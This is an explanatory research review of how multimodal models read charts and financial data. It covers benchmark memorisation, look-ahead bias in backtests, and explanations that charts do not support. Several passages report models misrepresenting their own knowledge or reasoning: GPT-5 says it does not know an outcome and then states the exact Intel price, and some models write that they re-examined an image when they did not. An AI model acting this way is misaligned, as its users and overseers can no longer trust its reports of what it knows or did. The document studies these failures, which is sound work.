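The model answered 98 charts correctly but got about 205 of their 980 variants wrong. It failed the other 50 charts but got about 256 of their 500 variants right. Because these gains outnumber the losses, its average rises by 3.5 points, even though it failed about a fifth of the variants of charts it had first answered correctly. Conditional variant accuracy shows the losses because it counts only the variants of those charts.

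Sharper images also partly hide the drop. CharXiv's redraws raised accuracy by almost 6 points before any data changed, and the variants benefit from the same sharpness. Averaged over all 15 models, the relative change in accuracy on the variants is +1.1% from the originals but −6.1% from the redraws.

### Printed values and drawn values

The models updated best when the new answer depended on text in the chart. Tang and colleagues had sorted the ChartMuseum questions into those that need almost only text, those easiest to answer from the marks, those answerable from either, and those that need both.

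| What the question needs | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Either text or marks | 62.0% | 46.4% |
| Both text and marks | 53.2% | 41.3% |
| Marks | 46.0% | 33.1% |

Conditional variant accuracy counts only variants of questions that the model originally answered correctly. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro updated its answer correctly on 95.2% of the variants that required reading the chart's text and 46.8% of those that required reading its marks. In one text question, the chart prints the number of parliamentary seats for each party. The data change raised the correct result of a simple calculation from 47 to 72, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave the new answer.

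Printed values probably explain much of the high update rate on ChartQA too. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract the visible text from each ChartQA image, then answer from that text alone. It got 74.1% right, compared with 87.4% when it had the image. On ChartMuseum, it got 15.2% right from the text and 61.3% with the image. A high update rate on ChartQA is therefore good evidence that a model reads the labels on a new chart, but weaker evidence that it can judge the height of an unlabelled bar.

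### The "Time Wasters" chart

One ChartMuseum chart shows activities as coloured bands along an age axis, with red for "Time Wasters". The question is which Time Waster lasts longest, and in the original chart the answer is watching TV. In one variant a different activity lasts longest, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still answered "watching TV".

Claude explained both answers by saying that watching TV ran from early childhood to age 32, which fits the original better than the variant. But its second explanation moved the starting age from 1–2 to 3–4 and added going to concerts, a red activity it had not listed before. GPT-5.4's two explanations had almost the same wording.

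Claude may have remembered the original chart or its answer. But it would also give the same response if it relied on a general belief that people watch TV all their lives, or if it misread the bands, which have irregular shapes and no marked endpoints. If there are only three red activities, a model that misjudges the variant has two possible wrong answers, and one of them is the old answer, so about half of its errors would match the old answer by chance.

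To check whether such reuse was common, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score, from 0 to 100, how much each variant's explanation repeated specific claims from the original's explanation. Across the same three models, explanations for stale predictions averaged 86 to 89, and those for noisy updates averaged 58 to 66. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an explanation that reaches the old answer will usually repeat the claim that supports it.

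### Why a model can fail a variant after reading the original

A model that fails a variant may still have read the original chart. On the unaltered redraws, which show the same data, models got a substantial share of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly on the original. The table pools results from all 15 models.

| Benchmark | Wrong on the redraw, same data | Wrong on the variants, new data |
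|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 5% | 10% |
| CharXiv | 17% | 33% |
| ChartMuseum | 22% | 45% |

Models fail about half as often with unchanged data as with new data. Some of the failures on new data come from models that guessed the original answer correctly without basing it on the data. Others come from models that read the original data properly and then made a mistake on the new data.

Variants can also be harder than the originals. One question is when an index of metals prices peaked. The original peak is in May 2024, which is labelled on the axis, but one variant moves it to December 2024, which has no label. GPT-5.4 worked out the month, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered November, the nearest labelled month. Both found the right part of the line, and their failure gives no reason to doubt that they read "May" from the original.

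New data may also bring two values so close together that nobody could rank them by eye. The answer program still ranks them, because it works from the numbers. Published charts pose the same problem. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, 10 of the 24 reviewed chart questions depended on a difference too fine to judge by eye.

The same model can look grounded or ungrounded depending on how difficult the charts are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct nearly always followed a change in bar height on Niu and colleagues' plain charts, whose meaningless names gave it no facts to recall. On ChartMuseum, it updated its answer correctly on only 37.2% of variants.

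Models' answers also vary between runs. Jiang and colleagues repeated the ChartMuseum test twice with five GPT models. The first run produced 321 cases in which a model answered the original correctly and at least one variant wrongly. Of these, 216 (67.3%) recurred in both later runs. This share ranged from 53.2% for GPT-4o to 76.5% for GPT-5.4.

That recurrence rate is weak evidence that any particular variant fails consistently, because a different one could fail each time. If a model read each of ten variants correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would misread at least one in 65% of runs. Zou and colleagues provide better evidence that some failures are systematic. For 21.8% of their problems, GPT-4o solved some versions but gave the same wrong answer to another version every time they repeated it.

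A single failed variant is therefore weak evidence against the original answer, but repeated stale predictions on one chart are stronger evidence. In the peak-year example, seven variants have a correct answer other than 2021. If a model misreads 20% of variants and then picks one of the five wrong years at random, it will answer 2021 on any one of those seven 4% of the time. The chance of two or more stale predictions is about 3%. Even so, a test with 142 such questions would produce about four charts with two or more stale predictions by chance.

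### Memorised benchmark charts

Jiang and colleagues state that their results do not distinguish memorisation from random variation, harder variants or misreading. Memorisation is plausible because the parts of the three benchmarks they used have public answers. The CharXiv variants come from the 1,000 charts for which Wang and colleagues published answers; Wang and colleagues withheld the remaining answers to prevent leaks.

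The results for two older models suggest that memorised answers are not the main cause of stale predictions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the highest stale rates of the nine proprietary models on ChartMuseum, at 13.5% and 12.8%. Tang and colleagues tested both models in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so the models' original training cannot have included its questions and answers. That training may have included some of the charts from the web.

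Other evidence does point to memorisation in particular models. *ChartAgent*, which describes a system that measures charts with software tools, reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes reached the correct answer after identifying the wrong parts of a chart. Both o3 and o4-mini also gave answers to several decimal places for values a person could hardly have read from the chart. The benchmarks were published before the models' training data ended.

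The team then collected 125 charts without printed values whose answers were not available online. Accuracy on them can be compared with accuracy on the charts without printed values in ChartBench, one of the public benchmarks:

| Model | ChartBench | New charts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.6% | 62.9% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.4% | 69.7% |

Only o3's score fell sharply, although the training data of all four models extend past ChartBench's release. The fall is consistent with the suspicion that o3 had memorised some of ChartBench. However, the two sets contain different questions, and most of o3's errors on the new charts were not large. Its average error was 9.1%, lower than every other model's except ChartAgent's.

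In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the inference directly by making models memorise a benchmark. They altered images so that the correct answer changed, for example by turning a speed limit of 35 into 45. Before the extra training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62.0% on the original images and 78.2% on the altered ones. After three training passes through the original questions and answers, it scored 99.0% on the original images and 56.0% on the altered ones.

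The drop is convincing because the untrained model shows that the altered images were no harder. Jiang and colleagues have no comparison like this for their variants. Testing people on the variants would help, since a similar drop among people would point to harder charts rather than memorisation.

Weaker exposure to a benchmark during training produces a smaller drop in score when the data change. When Park and colleagues mixed one benchmark into a training set of 665,000 examples, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 1.8 points lower on the altered images than on the originals. Trained without the benchmark, it scored 4.3 points higher on the altered images than on the originals.

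Their experiment also shows that the blind test can miss memorised answers. One version of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, trained three times on the benchmark, answered only 8.7% of the questions correctly without the images, down from 19.4% before that training. It had apparently tied the answers to the images, so withholding the images hid what it had memorised.

Passing the variants does not prove that a model read the original either. The Qwen model that had memorised nearly every original answer still got more than half of the altered images right. Such a model could recall the answer to an original chart and still read the data on a variant. Conditional variant accuracy measures how well a model handles new data on charts it has already answered correctly, however it reached the first answer.

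### Asking again in the same conversation

Jiang and colleagues test the original and its variants separately, so the model never sees its earlier answer. But analysts often upload a revised chart in the same conversation as the original. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both arrangements on 687 pairs of images, mostly puzzles about counts, shapes, positions and rules. The two images in each pair share a question but differ by a small edit that changes the correct answer.

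When the two images in a pair were shown in separate conversations, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer to both in 5.8% of the pairs where it got at least one right. The rate was 7.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Programs generated 515 of the pairs from templates, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of these repetitions.

Accuracy often fell when the model saw the edited image after answering the question about the first one. The share of pairs with both answers right fell from 80.2% to 49.3% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 81.2% to 69.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only from 77.1% to 76.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Starting a new conversation is an easy precaution when a debt chart has been revised.

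## Recalled figures in economic and financial analysis

Investors and economists often judge a forecasting method with a backtest, in which they use the method to forecast past events from the information available at the time, then compare the forecasts with what happened. Backtesting a language model is harder because its training text runs up to a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model may have memorized any outcome published before then. Researchers call the resulting error look-ahead bias.

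*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) describes a July 2020 headline reporting that Kodak's shares had tripled on a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. A model rated this as good news for the share price, with full confidence, and the shares rose 318% the next day. The model could have reached this answer by reasoning that the loan would help Kodak or by remembering the surge, which the press covered widely.

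### What the models remember

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured GPT-4o's recall by giving it only the name of a series and a date and asking for the figure. The series included inflation, unemployment, economic growth, bond yields, housing starts, payrolls, three stock indices and the share prices of more than 4,200 companies. Most of the data start in 1990. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so figures from then until February 2025 served as a control.

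| Series | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Dow Jones, daily close | 0.53% | 13.01% |
| Nasdaq, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |

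The control period is short, with 17 months for the monthly series and at most six quarters for growth, but the contrast is too large and too regular to be due to chance. GPT-4o's average error on monthly changes in payrolls rounds to zero over the nine years before the cutoff and is 97% afterwards.

Recall was more accurate for large companies than for small ones. For the decade before the cutoff, recalled share prices were off by an average of 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth.

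A small error does not always mean that the model recalled the figure. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the S&P 500's two previous closing values, GPT-4o's average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The index seldom moves far in a day, so repeating the previous day's value gives a close answer. The direction of the move is a better test of recall, and GPT-4o got it right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after it.

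Federal Reserve economists Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found less complete recall in another model. In *Total Recall?*, they asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly figures going back to the Second World War. It recalled inflation and unemployment well but missed many of the short swings in GDP growth and industrial production. Its GDP figures also mixed the first published estimate with later revisions, whichever one the prompt requested. If the first estimate for a quarter was 2% and the revised one 3%, the model might answer 2.5%, which no agency published.

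None of these questions came with a document, so the results measure the models' memory, not how well they read a table or chart.

### Why a good backtest proves little

Suppose a model forecasts whether inflation rose or fell in each of 100 past months and gets 80 right. If it remembers a share *r* of the outcomes and forecasts the rest with accuracy *s*, then

backtest accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*

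Many combinations of memory and skill give 80%:

| Outcomes remembered | Accuracy on the rest | Backtest accuracy | Accuracy on future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The first model is an excellent forecaster and the last is no better than a coin toss, but both score 80% in the backtest. Adding more past months would not distinguish them, because it would only measure the same 80% more precisely.

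Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that once a model has been trained on the outcomes, its output cannot establish what it would have forecast without that training. Poor forecasts don't rule out recall either, since a model may have memorized an outcome and still imitate a forecaster of the time.

Look-ahead bias can also affect analysis that involves no forecast. If an economist asks a model to rate the tone of a 2007 article about housing, a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis may rate it as gloomier than a reader in 2007 would have. Listing the risks in a 2007 earnings call has the same problem, because the model's training data includes information about which ones materialised. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if she knew what happened next. It usually wouldn't if she were copying a reported number from a filing, but it would if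 she were judging whether the number was worrying.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to use information from after a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked it for GDP growth in quarters after that. The result depended on whether the instruction was in the system prompt, which sets standing rules for a conversation, or in the user's message.

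| Place of the instruction | Refusals | Average error when it answered | Right about growth above or below 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 1 of 51 | 0.05 points | 98% |
| User's message only | 32 of 50 | 0.61 points | 67% |
| Both | 38 of 51 | 0.59 points | 69% |

The instruction had almost no effect when it appeared only in the system prompt. Placing it in the user's message led to many refusals and larger errors, which looks more like compliance. But the model had still memorized the figures, and it may have been withholding them rather than forecasting without them.

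In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured models' knowledge separately from what the models reported knowing. They built 2,226 multiple-choice questions from US economic data, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions between 1999 and 2026. Their main measure of knowledge excluded the 47% of numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. They also weighted the Federal Reserve's three possible decisions equally, because rates stayed unchanged in 78% of months. With these controls, guessing scores about 27%.

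GPT-5 scored 76% but claimed to know the answer only 38% of the time. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims of knowing from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. One prompt set the date to 31 December 2020 and asked for Intel's share price at the end of January 2021. GPT-5 replied that it did not know the outcome and predicted 55.51, which was exactly right and would count as an excellent forecast in a backtest.

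Discarding the questions a model labels as known does not help either. GPT-5 still got 75% right on facts from before its cutoff that it labeled as unknown, compared with 33% on facts from after the cutoff.

The formula for backtest accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much each model remembered. Qian and colleagues report each model's accuracy under the past-date instruction for periods before and after the point where its knowledge measurably ends. If accuracy in the later period reflects skill alone, and both periods are equally hard, the share remembered is the difference between the two accuracies divided by 1 minus the later one.

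| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Implied share remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 39% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 33% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 32% | 19% |

GPT-4o does worse here than its near-perfect recall of unemployment figures would suggest. The questions are harder because they include many individual share prices and leave out months when a series barely moved.

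### Hiding names and dates

If a model cannot identify the company or year a text is about, it should not be able to recall the outcome. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, made an early attempt to hide such information from GPT-3.5. They replaced company and product names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah" and simulated buying shares on good news and selling them on bad.

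Glasserman and Lin expected trading on headlines with the company names masked to earn less within the training period, because masking removes the model's hindsight, but it earned more. They attribute this to a distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's reading of the headline. For example, "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news, but a model trained on data showing that Google did well in 2019 may classify it as good. The result shows that distraction reduced returns more than look-ahead bias raised them, not that look-ahead bias was absent. After the training period, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

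Longer texts are harder to anonymize. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company and date. It named the company correctly for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones. It was less accurate on dates, giving the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls but only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's.

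Companies were much harder to identify from single headlines. For the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right one 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4% for a random guess, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

A model can recognise a company without remembering what happened to it. When GPT-4o was given a month of masked headlines about one company, it identified the company in 21% of cases from before its training cutoff and 29% of cases from after the cutoff. It could not have memorised the later outcomes, so it must have recognised those companies from general knowledge. Identifying a company therefore shows that the masking failed, but not that the model used a remembered outcome.

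### Models trained only on earlier text

A more thorough remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before the period it analyses. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages collected up to that year. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

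Yan and colleagues used the models to rate 61,290 sets of company news as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean version of the test, each year's model rated the next year's headlines, while in the biased version the 2024 model rated all of them. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its volatility, was 3.20 in the clean version and 3.65 in the biased one. When the signal was one standard deviation stronger, the next day's return was 0.283 percentage points higher in the clean version and 0.330 points higher in the biased one.

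Hindsight made this strategy look only about a sixth better than it was, perhaps because one-day reactions to individual headlines are hard to memorise, especially for a small model. In *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis*, Somoza, Didisheim and Fraschini (2025) found that look-ahead bias was negligible for smaller models and finer-grained data. A large model forecasting yearly growth could gain far more from hindsight than these results suggest.

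The main drawback of date-limited models is weaker general ability. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, scaled these models to 4 billion parameters and argue that little performance is lost. Yet their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. Gemma-3-1B, at about a quarter of the size, scored 58.5%. In Yan and colleagues' tests, however, the date-limited model predicted returns slightly better than Gemma-3-4B, even without hindsight.

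Small date-limited models also recall few exact figures. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them, including the 2014 version of DatedGPT, and all scored between 25% and 30%, about the same as guessing, on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. These models process only text, so an analyst can't use them to read a chart without hindsight.

### Testing after the cutoff

The alternative is to test an ordinary model only on events it cannot have seen. This requires knowing when its knowledge ends, which the developer's stated cutoff does not always show. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023.

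An investor could therefore gain ten more quarters of test data by using the measured date for Llama. That would be risky, because a model that fails one test of recall may still remember the period. Recent values in the prompt can make answers much more accurate, as the S&P 500 results show, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues found the same for older share prices. Using the stated cutoff is safer, though it gives up the ten extra quarters.

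The bigger problem is the wait for enough outcomes. Suppose a forecaster is right about the direction of inflation in 60% of months, and someone wants to test whether that record is better than chance. With 17 months of data, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, larger than the forecaster's 10-point advantage over a coin toss. The advantage reaches two standard errors only after 100 months, more than eight years, and the model will be obsolete by then. Forecasts for many companies at once provide data faster, but share prices tend to move together, so 100 companies in one month provide less evidence than 100 separate months would.

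Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting a long backtest and adding a few months of data from after the model's training cutoff as a check. Accuracy may be similar in the two periods only because the second is too short to reveal a difference. They argue that if there are enough later data to be informative, those data should be the main test.

A drop in performance after the cutoff can also mislead, because a trading strategy may stop working when the market changes. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compares models across different market periods alongside several quantitative baselines, which gives some indication of how much of a decline is due to market changes.

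Collecting forecasts before the outcome exists removes any doubt about whether the outcome came before the model's training cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic indicators, asking models for estimates in real time. This method yields only twelve results a year for each monthly indicator and can't be used on past data.

### Altered figures in company filings

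Analysts also ask models to read documents, and a model may give a remembered figure instead of the one on the page. Du and Tang (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* by asking six hosted models questions about figures in company filings. They changed the figures needed for the answers, recalculated the correct answers and left the original figures in as decoys. For instance, if a company's revenue was $500 million, the altered extract might give $620 million and list $500 million as the revenue for an earlier period.

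Across 99 questions, the models gave the altered answer and cited the right evidence 99.7% of the time without decoys and 99.5% with them. When they received no extract, they always declined to answer. These refusals don't prove that the models had no memory of the figures, as GPT-5's answer about Intel shows, but any such memory did not override the text.

However, the conditions were favourable because the models received short extracts containing the necessary facts. These extracts averaged 14 words in the main experiment. The result may not hold for a full report, where the altered figure would conflict with other tables and with the text. It is also weak evidence about charts. Lee and colleagues found that several models gave the known fact even when the chart contradicted it, although the questions covered subjects familiar to the models.

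Finding the right figure was a much bigger problem than memory. In the main experiment, which used 432 questions and unaltered figures, the models answered 99.5% of questions correctly when they received the exact facts as text. Accuracy fell to 47.2% when a keyword search selected passages from the filing, because the search often missed a needed figure or broke up the table that contained it.

Du and Tang counted an answer as correct only if its citations covered every input, such as both the numerator and the denominator of a ratio. Without that condition, accuracy with keyword search would have been 57.6%, so about 18% of the numerically correct answers lacked full support. Some of these may have come from memory or luck, and in others the model may have read the right passage but cited the wrong one. When the models instead received the company's full set of machine-readable figures,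 only about 1% of numerically correct answers lacked full support.

Altering figures is less informative when the task is a forecast than when it is reading, because the altered document determines the correct answer only in a reading task. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changing the numbers in financial statements reduced models' predictive accuracy to chance, which its author took as a sign of memorisation. But the company's real results followed from the real figures, so a model that relied entirely on the altered ones would also have forecast badly. The drop in accuracy is therefore consistent with models using the altered figures as well as with failed recall.

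Before trusting a model with a set of filings, an analyst can run a small version of this check by changing a few figures and seeing whether the answers change accordingly. She would still need to check that the model can find figures in a whole report. Mercor (2026), a company that tested models on financial documents, reports that when the information came only as images, models often picked the wrong element in a dense chart and returned a plausible value. A model could make these reading errors even if it had no memory of the company whose filings it was given.

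All of this evidence comes from experiments and simulated trading. None of it documents an analyst or fund acting on a figure that a model recalled, so it cannot show how often this happens in professional work.

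## Correct answers with explanations the chart does not support

Models usually explain their answers. If asked whether the debt ratio rose, a model might say yes, give the values for 2019 and 2024, and comment on the cause. A reader can check each of these claims against the chart and may find that the model misread it, even though the answer is correct.

In *Beyond Answer Correctness*, Dahiya and Saini found that 87.1% of one model's correct answers on 200 ChartQAPro questions came with at least one claim that the chart did not support. Extra training cut that share to 35.7%.

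They define the problem with two sets of responses: those with the right final answer, whatever else the model wrote, and those whose claims are all supported by the chart. "Yes, it rose from 68 to 71" belongs to both sets, while "Yes, it rose from 61 to 74" belongs only to the first. The 87.1% is the share of responses with the right final answer that make at least one claim the chart does not support.

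The summary in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, omits the model's name, how Dahiya and Saini extracted and judged the claims, and the definition of "unsupported". The model's reported near-perfect accuracy is also surprising, because Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, use ChartQAPro for its harder charts and questions. The 200 questions may have been unusually easy, or the grading lenient. Sampling error matters less, since the standard error with nearly 200 correct answers is about 2.4 percentage points.

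### One unsupported claim in five

A single unsupported claim is enough to put a response among the 87.1%, however minor the claim. Here are two invented explanations for the correct answer that the debt ratio rose:

| Claim | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chart shows debt as a percentage of output | The chart shows debt as a percentage of output |
| 2 | The ratio was 68 in 2019 | The ratio was 61 in 2019 |
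| 3 | The ratio was 71 in 2024 | The ratio was 71 in 2024 |
| 4 | The later value is higher, so the ratio rose | The later value is higher, so the ratio rose |
| 5 | Pandemic spending caused the rise | The axis runs from 0 to 100 |

Explanation A gives both values correctly. Its only unsupported claim is the remark about pandemic spending, which may well be true but is not shown in the chart. Explanation B misstates the 2019 value, which the answer depends on. Dahiya and Saini's measure does not distinguish between the two explanations, and neither does a count of unsupported claims, since each explanation has one out of five. The results differ only when the count is limited to errors in the two values needed for the answer, where A has none and B has one.

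Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers, each with an explanation that makes five claims. Exactly one claim is unsupported in 87 of the explanations, and none in the other 13. Of the 87 unsupported claims, 80 are side remarks and 7 are misread values. In that case, 87% of the explanations contain an unsupported claim, 17.4% of all claims are unsupported, and 7% of the explanations contain a misread value.

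The rate also rises with the length of the explanation. If each of *n* claims has the same independent probability *e* of being unsupported, the share of explanations with at least one such claim is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Claims per explanation | Unsupported claims that would give 87.1% | Unsupported claims that would give 35.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.6% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 9.7% | 2.2% |

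A model that writes twenty claims per answer could therefore reach 87.1% with fewer than one claim in ten unsupported. Training could also lower the rate just by making the model write less. If explanations shrank from ten claims to two and each claim remained as likely to be unsupported, the rate would fall from 87.1% to about 34%. Ruling this out would require the number of claims per explanation before and after training.

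### Flawed explanations in medicine

Jin, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with medical images two years earlier, in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024). They gave GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, 207 questions from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer, each in its own section. A physician from the relevant specialty then judged the three sections.

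GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. But 35.5% of its correct answers came with an explanation that was flawed in at least one section. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause.

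These figures depend heavily on who did the grading. When additional physicians judged 34 of the cases, their agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so some of the others may have missed errors. But the grading rules allowed a mark of "partially correct" for missing a minor detail, and some of the flaws may be no more serious than that.

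Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical thinking with multiple images*, repeated the exercise with newer models and assessed the individual steps of each explanation. Their 720 test cases have about eight images each. GPT-5-mini split the explanations into steps, and GPT-5 judged whether each step was factual and whether it was critical to the diagnosis. Two medical experts checked 202 steps and agreed well with GPT-5's judgements (kappas of 0.70 and 0.84).

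In the cases that GPT-5 answered correctly, 15.2% of all steps but only 4.1% of critical steps were wrong. The explanations averaged about nine steps, so if errors were independent, about 77% of the explanations behind correct answers would contain at least one wrong step. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would lower that figure. The reliability of the same explanations can still look very different depending on whether the measure is critical steps, all steps or whole explanations. Dahiya and Saini's 87.1% could likewise come from explanations in which most claims are sound.

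Misread or overlooked images were the most common problem here too, affecting 64% of the faulty steps across all cases.

### Matching steps to a reference

Checking every claim against the image requires a reliable judge. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) instead compares a model's steps with a list of reference steps. Its benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions, 252 of them about charts.

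To build each list, four open-weight models receive the image, the question and the correct answer, and write the steps that lead to that answer. Software merges steps with similar meanings, a fifth model checks the result, and a human annotator reviews it. The lists average 11.6 steps.

The tested model sees only the image and the question, and returns its own steps with its answer. A sentence encoder converts every step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software then pairs the model's steps with reference steps, using each step at most once and requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.35, where 1 is the maximum. Two scores follow:

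precision = matched steps / steps the model wrote

recall = matched steps / steps in the reference

Suppose the reference for the debt question has four steps: find the line, read 68, read 71 and compare them. A model that writes only "the ratio was 71 in 2024" and "it was higher than in 2019" matches two of the four steps, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5.

Barrios and Jin tested 20 models, including these five:

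| Model | Answers correct | Precision | Recall | Steps written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 0.925 | 0.479 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 0.978 | 0.669 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 0.701 | 0.765 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.2% | 0.819 | 0.704 | 10.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.7% | 0.961 | 0.370 | 3.9 |

Precision exceeded recall for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Barrios and Jin call this cherry-picking, meaning that the models write a few safe steps and leave out the rest. The scores combine right and wrong answers. For correct answers alone, Barrios and Jin say only that "a nontrivial fraction" have selective steps.

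In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered a geometry question about the shaded areas of three squares, but its solution matched 6 of the 31 reference steps, a recall of 0.19. The model calculated the areas, while the reference includes midpoints, diagonals and proofs that triangles are congruent. A short, valid solution can therefore have low recall.

The instructions also favoured short explanations from the tested models, which had to make the answer evident "without filler". At least one version of the prompt for the reference writers, by contrast, described 15 to 20 items as typical. Low recall therefore results partly from following instructions and is weak evidence that a model skipped the steps it did not write down.

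High precision doesn't guarantee that a model's steps are true either. LLaVA-v1.6-7B got three quarters of the answers wrong, yet 96% of its steps matched the reference. The encoder compares what sentences are about, so "the ratio was 61 in 2019" may well match "the ratio was 68 in 2019". A human annotator checked a sample of pairs chosen to include many hard cases and rejected 16 of the 53 that the software had matched.

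In one chart question, Gemma3-12B had to count the years in which a country's net national savings exceeded their average. It put the average at 9.5% when the true figure was 6.3%, and read 13.5% for a year whose value was 5.6%. Its explanation still got a recall of 1, because its eight steps counted as matching all six in the reference. Barrios and Jin argue that the precision of 0.75 exposed the two errors, but at most six of the eight steps could match, so precision would have been 0.75 even if every number had been right.

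For charts, comparing the numbers themselves is safer. *ChartR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) breaks each chart question into 4 to 10 sub-questions and scores the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. This makes a misread value easier to detect than in free text. But like Khanbayov and Kurban's separate queries, it cannot show that the model used the values from those steps in its main answer.

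### From the explanation back to the reading

Even a perfect check of an explanation would show only whether its claims are true, not how the model reached the answer. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journey Before Destination* that a model can go directly from its internal representation of an image and question to an answer, then write an explanation afterwards to justify it.

A model can describe a reading that never took place. In the clearest case, Asadi and colleagues' mirages, models described images they had not received. In a subtler case, a model writes that it is looking at the image again but does not. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests such statements by swapping the image partway through the model's reasoning. A model that really looks again should detect the change, but models often missed it and continued from what they had already written.

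Some second looks were genuine, however. In one bar chart, the black bar was originally the longest but was shorter in the swapped version, and the model changed its comparison accordingly. In a geometry problem, the model replaced the original 60° angle with the new 50° one and correctly recalculated the result as 130°. A model may write "let me check the chart again" whether or not it does so, and the user cannot tell from the words alone.

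A model could also read a chart correctly and then describe it wrongly, for example by registering that the debt ratio rose from 68 to 71 but writing that it rose from 65 to 70. The evidence for this is less direct, because most of it concerns wrong answers rather than wrong explanations. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine models with blank, noisy and conflicting images. In 72.9% of the samples, the model's internal activity preserved the relevant evidence but its answer was wrong. Tartaglini and colleagues' probes likewise recovered positions that models reported incorrectly. If a model can lose information between its internal activity and a one-word answer, it can presumably also lose it when writing an explanation.

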